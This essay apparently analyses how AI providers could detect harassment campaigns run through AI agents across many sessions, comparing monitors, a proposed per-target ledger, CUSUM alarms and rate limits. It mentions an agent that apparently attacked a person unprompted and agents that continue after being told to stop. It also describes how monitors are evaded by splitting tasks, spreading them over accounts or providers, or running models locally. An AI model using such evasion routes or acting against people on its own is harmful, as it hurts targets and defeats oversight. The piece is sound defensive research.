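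Most of the bounded memory's lead over the full-log reader on the reworded set comes from the 14 attacks where at least one session still looked suspicious. The bounded memory caught 13 of them, and the full-log reader caught eight. The other 12 attacks are more like the teacher's case because the judge found nothing wrong with any single session. On those, the two performed about the same, with the bounded memory catching six and the full-log reader five.

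Ranking messages by surprise also works poorly against a polite campaign, because an agent's ninetieth question about homework is among the least surprising messages in the log. The closest match in the benchmark is the "mosaic" attack, in which someone asks many harmless questions whose answers together reveal confidential information. The bounded memory caught it in both sets, and the full-log reader missed it in both. But each set had only one example, and the single-session judge also caught both, so at least one session in each looked wrong by itself.

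The rewriting left the benign histories unchanged, so the false alarms were identical in both sets and don't provide a second measurement of how often each detector flags innocent people. The hard benign cases came in only two forms: a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request, and an instruction split between parallel agents. Neither resembles a reporter seeking comment or a landlord chasing rent. Azarafrooz also warns that the samples are small, the prompts were first drafts and all the models came from one company, so the results can at most suggest the direction of an effect, not its size.

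### Ticking components off a list

Isak and Dressman (2026) argue in *Magnet* against relying on a single verdict on a compressed history, because nobody can know in advance which harmless-looking piece will matter later. They studied people who gather the parts of something harmful over several sessions. Splitting a harmful task between sessions raised the average success rate across nine models from 18.7% to 37.4%, although it made little difference for two of them.

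Their detector, Magnet, uses a list of components that experts have written for each kind of attack. For a phishing attack, the list might contain a login form, an email template and hosting instructions. After each session *j*, a model reads what the AI produced and fills in a row of ones and zeros, *v*ⱼ, with one entry per component. Magnet combines a user's rows with a logical OR:

*V* = *v*₁ OR *v*₂ OR … OR *v*ₙ

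An entry in *V* is 1 if the user obtained that component in any session. If three sessions give (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the combined row is (1, 1, 0), so the user has two of the three components. Magnet flags a user whose row covers a chosen share of the components on any attack's list, and it can show the reviewer which ones are present.

Magnet does not use the user's prompts because people can easily disguise their reasons. Tian and colleagues found that instructions generally helped their monitors. Both approaches make sense for detecting campaigns. A detector can count acts from the tool calls, which are hard to disguise, and a reviewer can then use the instructions to judge the purpose of those acts.

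Isak and Dressman tested three detectors on 336 user histories. Precision is the share of flagged histories that contained an attack, recall is the share of attacks that the detector flagged, and F1 is an average of the two (the harmonic mean).

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attacks caught (of 168) | Innocent histories flagged (of 168) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% | 75 | 3 |
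| Memory of the 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% | 126 | 6 |

Magnet's precision is calculated from its recall and F1. The last two columns assume that half of the histories were attacks, which fits all the percentages exactly. Under that assumption, looking across sessions caught 46 more attacks, and replacing the memory with Magnet's list caught another five.

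The innocent histories mixed real ChatGPT conversations with failed attacks. They apparently included no deliberately difficult cases, such as a company that builds fake phishing emails to train its staff. The test also covered only two kinds of harm, phishing and incendiary devices. Magnet can't detect an attack that no expert has broken down in advance.

The OR is the main problem for detecting campaigns. Repetition is the harm in a harassment campaign, but a second copy of a component adds nothing, since 1 OR 1 is still 1. Isak and Dressman wanted this property, and it worked in their test. When they repeated one session's messages up to 25 times, the recall of the 20-message memory fell from 59% to 43% because the copies crowded out other evidence, while Magnet's recall stayed between 62% and 73%.

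Suppose an expert's checklist for harassment had five items: an email, a review, a public reply, a complaint and a sign-up in the target's name. The teacher's harasser could complete it within two days, and the row would look the same on day 30 as on day 2. A real parent who wrote one email, one review and one complaint would match three of the five items.

### What providers have disclosed

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) acknowledges that a message may seem harmless while a pattern across conversations suggests something worse. Automated systems look for suspicious content and behaviour, and trained reviewers then consider the flagged activity along with the person's behaviour over time. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts. However, the post is mainly about violence. Human review also follows a flag, so an account with 240 unremarkable acts might never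 reach a reviewer.

OpenAI has agreed not to keep some business customers' prompts or the model's responses. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the existing safety checks for these customers judged each interaction individually, so they could not have detected a campaign. In August, the company previewed Private Safety Processing, an automated system that looks for patterns across related interactions. The risks OpenAI mentions include people who coordinate across accounts and agents that continue after being told to stop, both of which could be part of a campaign.

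When the system finds a problem, OpenAI's staff learn only its category and severity. The customer has the messages and can investigate. That could work well if the customer is an honest company with one abusive user. If the customer is the operator, though, only the person whose agent sent 90 emails can check whether they were reasonable, unless that person chooses to share the evidence. OpenAI's developer documentation now lists the system among its data controls.

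Anthropic kept the evidence itself, at least at first. It required business customers using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

In November, EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported that OpenAI now monitors its models across most internal and external uses, including all internal uses that involve tools. "Most" doesn't specify which customers' agents the company monitors, and monitoring an agent doesn't necessarily mean linking its activity across sessions.

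OpenAI's April and August posts don't mention grouping activity by the person it concerns. The company may do this without disclosing it, since a published detection method is easier to evade. Anthropic withheld its summarizer's exact prompt for a similar reason. But a provider that groups activity only by account would have trouble distinguishing the teacher's harasser from the small shop with 240 customers.

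### A ledger of acts by operator and target

A campaign detector could borrow Magnet's memory of short, checkable facts but count acts instead of ticking boxes, and keep a separate count for each person. The ledger below is a proposal, not a tested system. Its basic quantity is

*N*(*o*, *t*) = *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ

where *o* is an operator, *t* is a target, and *a*ⱼ is the number of acts in session *j* that are addressed to the target, concern the target or use the target's name. The sum covers all of the operator's sessions within a set period. The ledger would work as follows:

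1. Whenever an agent sends, posts or submits something, a model identifies the person the act concerns. Web searches and unsent drafts don't count.
2. The system finds that person's page in the operator's ledger, matching a second detail such as the school or town as well as the name. It adds a line with the date, the channel, the recipient and the sender's name.
3. When the agent reads incoming mail, the system notes any reply that answers the question or asks the sender to stop.
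4. If the count passes a threshold and the page meets the draft rule's third condition, for example through several false names or persistence after a refusal, a model summarises the acts on that page for a human reviewer.

The last step applies hierarchical summarization to one target. All 240 acts involving the teacher would fit in one batch, even if the operator's account had 20,000 other interactions. The reviewer could also read the instructions behind those acts.

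If all the teacher's acts go through one customer account, its page fills up like this:

| End of day | Emails | Reviews | Public replies | Complaints and sign-ups | All acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 40 |
| 13 | 39 | 26 | 22 | 17 | 104 |
| 30 | 90 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 240 |

With a threshold of 100, the page would reach a reviewer on day 13, with 136 acts still to come. The false names would already satisfy the third condition. The shop's 240 messages would produce 240 one-line pages, none of them near the threshold.

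The count still works with some mistakes. If the model failed to identify the teacher in one act out of five, the page would grow by 6.4 acts a day and pass 100 on day 16. Merging people who share a name is more dangerous, because it could make an innocent operator look like a harasser.

With a ledger, the provider also doesn't have to find the moment when a campaign becomes harmful. Monitors are bad at this even within one conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts. Monitors that focused on the agent's actions scored 0.95 at distinguishing conversations with a split-up harmful task from benign ones (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But every monitor was poor at raising its first alert after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the task was complete. In the teacher's case, there may be no single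 act that a monitor should flag.

The ledger works the same way whether the operator or the agent chose each act. Scott Shambaugh thinks it most likely that the operator of the agent that attacked him never asked for the hostile article. A ledger would have recorded the article on Shambaugh's page either way, although one article and a few comments would be far below any sensible threshold.

Providers could also look in the notes an always-on agent has to keep to continue a task from one day to the next. Isak and Dressman left such memory out of their tests but suggest that it could be an easy place to check for misuse. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before its Dots agents act. If a check like this used the ledger, a provider could pause the agent before its next email instead of finding the campaign in the logs afterwards.

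A human would still need to review the ledger. A residents' group whose agent sends 400 genuine letters to a councillor has a longer page than the teacher's harasser, and it meets the same conditions if the councillor has already answered. Keeping the ledger also means recording whom every customer's agent writes to or about, which intrudes on privacy.

### Where the count breaks up

**Several accounts at one provider.** If the teacher's harasser opened four accounts instead of one, each could have a page with 60 acts, and none would reach 100. The provider could add up the pages by target and check whether the accounts share a linking key. Isak and Dressman suggest payment methods, device fingerprints, login tokens and IP addresses as linking keys, but they tested Magnet only with a single user ID. OpenAI says it can ban a user's other accounts, so it must have some way to link them.

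The opposite problem arises when a business builds a product on a provider's model. Ten thousand people may use the product through one customer account. If several of them have written about the same head teacher, the ledger would treat them as one operator unless the business passes on a separate identifier for each user.

A ledger that counts only tool calls misses what the user does outside the agent. In the *Doe* case, ChatGPT allegedly wrote dozens of reports about one woman, but her ex-boyfriend distributed them himself, so such a ledger would have no entries about her. The provider could keep a separate count of documents about a named private person, but it would also pick up biographers, people preparing for a custody hearing, and people who talk to a chatbot every evening about a difficult relative.

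Shambaugh's attacker switched between models from different companies. If the teacher's harasser divided the work evenly between two providers, each would record 120 acts and would pass the threshold of 100 only on day 25. With three providers, each would record 80 and none would raise an alarm. Lowering the threshold would help, but it would also flag more innocent customers. Providers could instead compare the names of targets, but they would then be sharing information about people who are not their customers and may not know that the ledger exists.

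**Models on private machines.** If an operator downloads a model and runs it at home, no AI provider has a record of the sessions. This takes some technical skill, but a model doesn't need to be especially capable to write a polite email to a school.

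## Setting the alarm level

The ledger sends a page to a reviewer once that page holds 100 acts, but 100 was only an example. A lower threshold would catch the teacher's harasser sooner but also flag more reporters, landlords and residents' groups. How many more depends on how rare campaigns are and how many innocent people the detector watches, and test scores usually don't reflect either of these.

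### Why a good test score can mislead

Isak and Dressman tested Magnet, which checks for the components of an attack, and found that 95.5% of its alarms were correct. That percentage depends on how common attacks are, and about half of the test histories seem to have been attacks. If so, Magnet caught 75% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 3.6% of the innocent histories (6 of 168).

Suppose a provider runs Magnet on a million accounts and 1 in 10,000 is running a campaign, though nobody knows the true share. Magnet would catch 75 of the 100 campaigns, but it would also flag 3.6% of the other 999,900 accounts, or about 35,700. Reviewers would open about 476 innocent accounts for each campaign they found.

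| Share of accounts running a campaign | False alarms per campaign caught | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (the test) | 0.05 | 95% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.9 | 52% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.7 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 48 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 476 | 0.2% |

Magnet makes mistakes at the same rate in every row. To reach one false alarm per catch in the last row, it could flag only about 1 innocent account in 13,000. A test with 168 innocent histories is too small to establish a rate that low. Even the measured false-alarm rate of 3.6% is uncertain, since six false alarms in 168 histories are consistent with a true rate from about 1.3% to 7.6%. To be 95% sure of a rate below 1 in 13,000, a developer would have to run the detector on about 40,000 innocent histories with no false alarms.

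Rarity can also change which detector looks better. The detector that judges each session separately had a far lower F1 score than Magnet, but it flagged only three innocent histories. If attacks were as rare as 1 in 10,000, it would produce about 400 false alarms per attack caught, fewer than Magnet. However, it would miss more than half of the attacks, and a difference of three histories could easily be due to chance.

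A paper's definition of "precision" is also worth checking. In CSTM-Bench, the benchmark of invented agent histories, Azarafrooz defines it as one minus the false-alarm rate, which doesn't depend on how common attacks are. The bounded memory's precision of 89% therefore means that it flagged 11% of innocent histories. If real traffic had the same mix of innocent histories and 1 history in 10,000 were an attack, fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be correct.

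### Adding up the evidence day by day

Another weakness of a simple count is that someone has to choose the period it covers. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page proposed in 1954, is a standard statistical method for detecting that a rate has risen at an unknown date.

Suppose the teacher normally gets one email a day from strangers. The campaign adds three, making four. If strangers write independently of one another and at a steady average rate, the daily counts follow a Poisson distribution. A day with *x* emails is then 3ˣ*e*⁻² times as likely at a rate of three a day as at a rate of one. The day's score is the logarithm of that ratio:

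score = *x* ln 3 − (3 − 1) = 1.0986*x* − 2

An empty day scores −2, a day with one email −0.90 and a day with four 2.39. The detector keeps a running total but never lets it fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + 1.0986*x* − 2)

Without the floor at zero, a normal year would leave the total at about −330, and a campaign would need more than four months just to bring it back to zero.

Nobody knows a campaign's rate in advance, so the designer chooses an increase worth catching. The test uses a rate of three, although the campaign produces four. The slight mismatch makes little difference here, since the total rises by an average of 2.39 a day during the campaign, compared with 2.55 for a test designed for exactly four.

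In this invented run of days, the campaign starts on day 4:

| Day | Emails from strangers | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0 | −2.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.39 | 2.39 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.30 | 3.69 |
| 6 | 5 | 3.49 | 7.18 |
| 7 | 4 | 2.39 | 9.58 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.30 | 10.87 |
| 9 | 5 | 3.49 | 14.37 |

An alarm set at 5.5 goes off on the campaign's third day, and one set at 13.8 on its sixth.

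### Choosing the threshold

Lorden (1971) connected the threshold to false alarms in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, and Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain the argument in *Beyond boundaries*. In this argument, a new test starts every morning, each with its own total and no floor at zero. While the mail is normal, any one of these tests has a chance of at most *e*⁻ᵃ of ever reaching a threshold *a*. Lorden proved that the first alarm from the whole series then takes at least *e*ᵃ days on average. CUSUM's total is always the highest of these totals, or zero if they are all negative, so the same guarantee applies to it.

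For the delay, *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) gives a rough formula: divide the threshold by the average daily gain.

| | Alarm at 5.5 | Alarm at 13.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay by the rough formula | 2.3 days | 5.8 days |
| Delay allowing for whole-day counts | About 3.1 days | About 6.6 days |
| Average time between false alarms, per person | At least 245 days | At least 985,000 days |
| False alarms among ten million people | Up to 41,000 a day | Up to 10 a day |

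The rough formula is too optimistic because the total moves in jumps and usually overshoots the threshold. Overshooting also makes false alarms rarer than the guarantee requires. At the lower threshold, the daily probabilities give an average of about 1,500 days between false alarms per person, or about 6,700 false alarms a day among ten million people. A developer can get exact figures from software, such as the function for Poisson counts that Knoth documents in *pois.cusum.arl*.

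Raising the threshold from 5.5 to 13.8 delays detection by about three and a half days and cuts the permitted false alarms by a factor of 4,000. The delay is worth accepting for a month-long campaign of polite emails. It might not be for a threat of violence, but a content filter should catch that.

An alarm based on a single day's count does much worse. To keep false alarms down to about one a day among ten million people, its threshold would have to be ten emails in a day. A campaign averaging four emails a day would take about four months to produce such a day, three months after this one has ended.

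A company can also start from the number of alarms its reviewers can handle. For at most *R* false alarms a day among *N* people, the threshold is ln(*N*/*R*). Twenty reviewers who each check 30 cases a day can handle 600, so for ten million people the threshold is 9.7, and the alarm takes about five days to go off. This calculation allots all 600 reviews to false alarms and leaves none for real campaigns.

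### Why real mail breaks the guarantee

All these figures assume that the Poisson model describes ordinary mail. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls it "extremely oversimplified" to assume a single distribution before the change and another after it. The paper develops a detector that requires less information about normal data but still assumes that observations are independent when nothing has changed.

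Small departures from the model can cause many more false alarms. Suppose the teacher still averages one email a day, but half of all days bring none, a quarter bring one, an eighth bring two, and so on. The variance is now two instead of one. With the alarm at 13.8, the guaranteed time between false alarms falls from 985,000 days to about 245, the same as for an alarm at 5.5 under the Poisson model. The company may get thousands of false alarms a day instead of the limit of 10 it intended.

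Ordinary events also bunch messages together. If parents send five, six, four and five emails in the four days after school reports come out, the total reaches 13.97 and sets off the higher alarm. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) point out that people on social networks are influenced by their own past behaviour and by their friends, so their actions aren't independent. A news story can raise the counts of thousands of people at once, so an average of 10 false alarms a day could mean none for most of the year and a few thousand on the day of a scandal, when reviewers are already busy.

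Disease surveillance is a useful comparison because health agencies also look for small increases in noisy counts. Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017), in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, ran 21 methods on simulated weekly case counts, many with trends, seasonal patterns and extra variance. Outbreaks affected 6.2% of the weeks, so they were far more common than campaigns probably are.

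| Method | Outbreak-free weeks with an alarm | Outbreaks detected | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 44.0% | 80.5% | 9.5% |
| CUSUM with expected counts from a regression model | 44.2% | 84.4% | 9.9% |
| Seasonal Poisson regression | 3.3% | 67.8% | 42.3% |
| Seasonal negative binomial regression | 0.7% | 44.8% | 68.4% |

The intended false-alarm rate was 0.5%. The researchers used default or recommended settings, so 44% isn't the best CUSUM can do, and they note that it may still be useful for gradual events. The last two methods differ mainly in that the negative binomial model allows for extra variance, which cut false alarms by almost four-fifths but also lost a third of the detections. Even at 0.7%, a service watching ten million people would get 70,000 false alarms a week.

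The alarm can catch slow campaigns late or miss them, because the teacher's total rises on average only if more than 1.82 emails arrive a day. A campaign that adds one email a day would take around seven weeks to reach the alarm level of 13.8, and one that adds an email every other day may never reach it.

One remedy is to run a second CUSUM on monthly counts. If someone normally gets one message a month of the relevant kind, a campaign that raises this to four is equivalent to the teacher's case for the detector, with months in place of days. An alarm level of 10.4 would still allow at most about 10 false alarms a day among ten million people, and detection would take about five months. James Florence's campaign, at about three messages a month, lasted 19 months. *Quickest Change Detection* also describes tests that estimate the new rate from the data instead of fixing it in advance. These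 tests need a stored history, but a limited window of recent data can be enough.

### A baseline for each person

Someone who gets 50 emails a day from strangers would set off the teacher's alarm on the first morning. Testing each person against their own normal rate *b*, for example with a score of *x* ln 3 − 2*b* for a tripling, would correct this, but it would miss the same campaign of three emails a day among the other 50. To find the campaign, the service would first have to link the sending accounts and then count only their messages.

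A service also has to learn each person's normal rate from past data, which may already include part of the campaign. *FluBreaks*, a study of early warning from flu searches, took its baseline from seven weeks of data and left a one-week gap before the current week. The gap keeps the first days of an outbreak out of the baseline, but a long campaign would still enter it. By day 30, 22 of the 49 baseline days would fall within the teacher's campaign, and the estimated normal rate would have risen from 1 to 2.3. After eight weeks, every baseline day would fall within the campaign.

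Longer baselines dilute this effect and reduce random error. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* compared baselines of different lengths at about one false alarm every 200 days. The method detected 40% of outbreaks in their first week with a 7-day baseline, 33% with a 14-day baseline and 60% with a 28-day baseline, so detection didn't improve steadily with baseline length.

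A very long baseline can become outdated when people change jobs, publish books or get elected. A reasonable compromise is to stop updating the baseline once the total starts climbing, and to compare the person with others in a similar position. If every teacher at a school gets more mail in the same week, the cause is probably the school reports. If the person has no history, the service can use only the comparison group.

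### Combining weak signals

The volume of emails alone is seldom enough to show that someone is the target of a campaign. When the teacher's total reaches 5.5, the recent emails are about 245 times as likely at the raised rate as at the normal one. If 1 person in 10,000 is a target, the odds are still about 41 to 1 against the teacher being one. These odds are rough, partly because CUSUM uses the start date that makes the evidence look strongest.

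Suppose there are three more clues, with invented weights. The sending accounts all opened in the same week, which is 20 times as likely in a campaign as otherwise. The senders continued after getting a full answer, which is 10 times as likely, and they keep changing the subject, which is 3 times as likely. If the clues are independent, their weights multiply to 600, and the odds become about 15 to 1 in favour of a campaign. The detector adds the natural logarithm of 600, about 6.4, to the CUSUM total.

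If the clues all have the same cause, multiplying their weights counts one fact three times. The unpaid kitchen staff would match on several clues, all because of one dispute over wages. In the teacher's case, if the other two clues add no information beyond the first, the combined weight is only 20 and the odds are still 2 to 1 against. A company therefore has to estimate the weights together, using cases reviewers have already decided, including some that involve innocent groups.

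A report from the target may be the most useful clue, because it changes the base rate. If 1 in 20 of the accounts that people report is running a campaign, Magnet's error rates would produce about one false alarm per campaign caught, instead of 476. *Validity and timeliness of syndromic influenza surveillance* describes starting a CUSUM's total above zero so that an alarm comes sooner. A service could do the same for anyone who says they are being harassed, but targets who can't report would not benefit.

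### Testing on realistic traffic

A developer should measure false alarms separately for ordinary and hard benign cases, because a small group of hard cases can produce most of the false alarms. In CSTM-Bench, the bounded memory raised no alarms on 14 ordinary histories but flagged 3 of 14 hard ones. Suppose 1 account in 100 is a hard case and the detector raises no false alarms on the rest. Among a million accounts, it would flag about 2,100 innocent ones. If 100 campaigns were also present, it would catch 73 of them, or one for every 29 false alarms. The false-alarm rate on ordinary accounts is also uncertain, since zero alarms on 14 histories is consistent with a rate as high as 19%. Azarafrooz says that the scores don't support claims about rates on real production traffic.

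Isak and Dressman mixed innocent sessions into their attack histories, and the detectors performed about as well as before. This suggests that innocent activity doesn't easily hide an attack in a busy account's history, but it doesn't show how often the detectors would flag busy accounts with no attack.

A better test would use the method of Bédubourg and Le Strat, who added outbreaks of known size and date to background data. A company could run its detector on live traffic without acting on the alarms, and add simulated campaigns at several speeds. It would then know which simulated campaigns the detector missed. Reviewers would still have to judge the other alarms, along with a random sample of accounts that raised none, since some real campaigns will be among them. The trial should last long enough to include school holidays, an election or a big news story, and the company should report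 the number of alarms on the worst day as well as the daily average.

Results from deployed systems also need careful interpretation. SynchroTrap was almost always right on Facebook, but it only flagged clusters of at least 200 accounts, which amounts to a very high alarm level.

Counting successful appeals is a poor substitute for checking alarms directly. Many wrongly flagged people don't appeal, and some appeals succeed for the wrong reason. The count would include the restored account in the *Doe* case as a false alarm, although, if Doe is right, the man was using it to write reports about her.

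## Rate limits for senders and for recipients

A rate limit caps how many messages or sign-ups a service accepts in a given period. Unlike an alarm, it doesn't require evidence or a reviewer's time. It works even where the service can't read what people write. WhatsApp, for example, encrypts its users' messages and still limits how often they can forward them. Mistakes also do less harm, because someone who hits a limit by accident may wait a day, while someone whom a reviewer mistakes for a harasser may lose an account. But the schoolteacher's harasser sends very little from any one account, so a limit helps only if the service counts activity across accounts.

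### The token bucket

Many services enforce limits with a method called a token bucket. Suppose each account has a bucket that holds up to 20 tokens and gains one every 72 minutes, or 20 a day. Each message uses up a token, and when the bucket is empty, the service refuses or delays the next message. An account that has been quiet can therefore send 20 messages at once, then one every 72 minutes. In *t* days it can send at most

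20 + 20*t*

messages, so a limit of "20 a day" allows 40 on the first day.

The designer sets the refill rate, which controls volume over weeks, separately from the capacity, which controls bursts. 360dialog's *Capacity, Quality Rating, and Messaging Limits*, a guide for businesses that send WhatsApp messages through software, gives a limit of 50 requests a second with bursts of up to 150. Such a limit protects servers but is too high to protect the people receiving the messages.

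Even the limit of 20 messages a day would allow the teacher's 15 accounts to send up to 9,300 messages in 30 days, but they carry out only 240 acts.

### What to count

| What the service counts | Example limit | Effect on the campaign | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per account | 20 a day | None, since each account acts about once every two days | Very busy users |
| Messages per operator | 20 a day across all accounts | None, since the campaign totals eight acts a day | A shop that answers 120 customers a day |
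| Unanswered emails from one account to one recipient | One a month | 15 emails instead of 90, if nobody replies | Anyone who writes again because nobody answered |
| Emails from strangers to one inbox | Three a day | Holds back about one in four | Every other stranger |

A limit per operator mainly stops people from multiplying their allowance by opening more accounts. WhatsApp switched businesses to this kind of limit in October 2025. Alibaba Cloud's *Changes to WhatsApp messaging limits* (2025) explains that all of a business's phone numbers now share one limit, which starts at 250 and can rise in steps until it is removed. If each number had its own limit of 250, a business with 15 numbers could send 3,750 messages. But a limit high enough for an honest shop is still far more than the teacher's harasser needs.

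Charging for messages has the same weakness. Dataconomy's *WhatsApp Business gets hit with new messaging limits* (2025) reports that businesses would get 250 free broadcast messages a month and pay for the rest. At an invented price of five cents a message, all 240 acts against the teacher would cost $12.

Limits on unanswered messages are more promising. WhatsApp began testing one in October 2025, according to Engadget's *WhatsApp will test a monthly cap on messages ignored by recipients*. Each message counts towards a monthly cap until the recipient replies, even if several go to the same person. Betti, who heads the industry body MEF, writes that senders near the cap see a warning and WhatsApp then blocks further messages to people who haven't replied.

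A year later, Pulzo's *WhatsApp limita a 150 el número de chats nuevos* (2026) reported that personal accounts could start only 150 new chats a month. El Pilón's *¿Podría usted quedarse sin enviar mensajes en WhatsApp?* reported that some users already had to wait for the monthly reset to start another.

Both caps count across everyone an account writes to, and WhatsApp aims the first at high-volume senders. An account that sends six unanswered messages a month would almost certainly stay below that cap. To help the teacher, a cap would have to be much lower and apply separately to each pair of sender and recipient.

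Lifting a sender's limit whenever the recipient replies would also cause trouble. A school office answers polite questions as part of its job, so an account could escape the limit by asking one. It would be safer to lift the limit only when the recipient explicitly accepts more messages, for example by adding the sender as a contact.

### Three messages a day to one inbox

A cap on the recipient's side works however many accounts the operator has. In the earlier example, strangers send an average of four emails a day, three of them from the campaign. If exactly four arrived every day, a cap of three a day would hold back one in four. But daily counts vary, and a quota that resets at midnight loses whatever went unused on quiet days, so under the Poisson model it would hold back about one in three. A token bucket that gains three tokens a day and can store nine carries unused capacity over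 to busier days, which lowers the share to about one in four. Without a campaign, even the quota that resets at midnight would delay only eight or nine emails a year.

But the cap can't separate genuine strangers from the campaign's senders. If the emails arrive in random order, it holds back 22 or 23 of the campaign's 90 emails in a month and 7 or 8 of the 30 genuine ones. If the campaign's three emails arrive first each day, all 90 get through and the genuine ones are held back. The cap is then worse than having none, because it lets the harasser shut parents out of the school's inbox.

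The service can prevent this by giving each sender a small allowance of their own. A parent's first email would always arrive immediately, but a second would wait if the first had not been answered. If the service has already linked the 15 accounts, it can also give them one shared allowance.

If the service delivers held messages later, the queue grows by one a day and the school eventually reads them all. Putting them in a separate folder that someone checks once a week would at least replace daily interruptions with one weekly task.

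The service should also keep counting the messages it holds back. If the CUSUM detector counted only delivered emails, a cap of three would keep every day's score at or below 1.30. The higher alarm would then take at least 11 days to go off, compared with about a week without the cap.

Private individuals can restrict messages from strangers more tightly than a school can, because a school has to publish an address that any parent can use. In December 2026, for example, WhatsApp was testing "username keys", short codes meant to reduce spam from strangers (Qureshi, 2026, *WhatsApp is Making it Harder for Strangers to Message You on iPhone*).

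### What forwarding limits achieved

WhatsApp's forwarding limits are the best-known test of whether small obstacles change behaviour. In 2018 WhatsApp limited people in India to forwarding a message to five chats at a time, and it later extended the limit worldwide. In April 2020 it lowered the limit to one chat at a time for messages that had already been forwarded many times.

Meta's *Keeping WhatsApp Personal and Private* (2020) reports a 25% fall in forwards after the earlier limits. TNW's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in 'viral message' forwards after applying limits* (2020) reports that WhatsApp announced a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages after the stricter limit. Both figures come from the company and only compare the periods before and after the limits. Still, a 70% fall within about two weeks is hard to attribute to anything other than the stricter limit.

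In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) simulated the earlier limit on networks of real public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. They modelled a rumour as an infection that spreads between groups. Compared with a limit of 256 chats, a limit of five slowed the spread up to a hundredfold, but a sufficiently viral message still reached the entire network quickly.

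Delay is useful against rumours because people lose interest in them. In the groups that Melo and colleagues monitored, 80% of images circulated for no more than two days. Delay is less useful against someone with a grudge, which can last for months. A forwarding limit also applies only to copies, and the teacher's harasser sends a newly written message each time.

### When other people's websites send the messages

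The sign-ups in the teacher's name resemble an older attack called subscription bombing. *Untraceable Email Cluster Bombs* warned that software could find web forms that collect email addresses and enter a victim's address in large numbers of them. At the time, MSN's search engine listed about five million pages for free email newsletters. Each newsletter is legitimate, as is its sender, and each website receives only one request, so a rate limit on any single website would have no effect.

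The usual defence is confirmed opt-in. The website sends one email with a link and adds the address to its list only if the recipient clicks the link. If someone signs the teacher up for 20 weekly newsletters, the teacher gets 20 confirmation requests in total instead of 20 newsletters every week.

Confirmed opt-in protects much less against a fast attack, because submitting someone's address to a thousand forms still produces a thousand confirmation requests. Only the mail host receives all of them. It could move automated messages from unfamiliar websites into a separate folder during the flood, but a genuine password reset would end up there too.

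### Hate raids and the price of a new account

A rate limit on each sender is less effective when one person can easily use many accounts. This was very easy on Twitch, a live video site. In 2021 attackers carried out a wave of "hate raids" there, in which dozens of automated accounts flooded a streamer's chatroom with racist and antisemitic messages.

*Hate Raids on Twitch* (Han, Seering and colleagues, 2023) analysed 244 million chat messages from 9,664 popular channels over two weeks in September and found 60 raids. The median raid involved 32 accounts and 36 messages, and most raids lasted less than 16 seconds. About 81% of the accounts sent only one message in a raid, so even a cap of one message per account would have let most of the abuse through.

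A cap on the chatroom would have worked better. Suppose newcomers to a channel share a bucket that holds five tokens and gains one every ten seconds, and each message uses one token. At most 6 of the 36 messages would then appear in 16 seconds. Recipient limits are much more effective against bursts like this than against a campaign of eight acts a day.

Han and colleagues excluded small channels for privacy reasons, and their data missed the longest attacks. One streamer they interviewed described a raid that took up about three and a half hours of a four-and-a-half-hour stream. Over several weeks, more than 70 people sent another interviewee screenshots of an address associated with that streamer.

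Some of the attacks consisted entirely of permitted acts. Another study, also titled *Hate Raids on Twitch* (2023), examined what users wrote about the raids. Users described accounts that repeatedly followed and unfollowed a streamer. Each follow set off an animation and a sound during the broadcast. Banning the accounts didn't solve the problem, because more came back under new names and each ban put another notification in the chat.

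Han and colleagues argue that Twitch might have prevented many of the attacks by limiting account creation and making new accounts wait before they could take part. They estimate that 25% of the raiding accounts were created within two days of first use. That figure is uncertain because Twitch had disabled most of the accounts, and the researchers could retrieve information on only 33. If it is right, a two-day wait would have stopped about a quarter of the accounts, at least until the attackers started creating them earlier.

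Twitch's *Securing your Chat with Phone and Email Verification* (2021) announced that streamers could require some or all chatters to verify a phone number, for instance only those whose accounts were less than a week old. One number can verify up to five accounts, and if Twitch suspends one of them, it suspends the others too. A raid with 32 accounts would need seven phone numbers, and the teacher's harasser would need three. Needing that many numbers would probably deter a bored teenager, but not someone prepared to spend a month on one target.

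The evidence that verification worked is weak. Reports of hateful conduct rose by 27% in 2021 but fell towards the end of the year, after Twitch introduced optional verification and other measures, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Twitch enforcement rate on reports of violations dropped to 11% in 2021*. Twitch also removed more than 15 million bots that year, according to Kotaku's *Twitch purged over 15 million hate raid bots last year*, and sued two alleged raiders, according to Engadget's *Twitch will launch an improved reporting and appeals process in 2022*. Any of these measures could explain the fall. In March 2022 a new wave of raids came from people who typed the messages themselves, and Han and colleagues doubt that defences against bots would have stopped them.

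Small streamers most needed verification but also risked the most by requiring it. The study of users' comments found that they avoided such checks for fear of driving away viewers. One viewer reported leaving any channel where only followers could chat.

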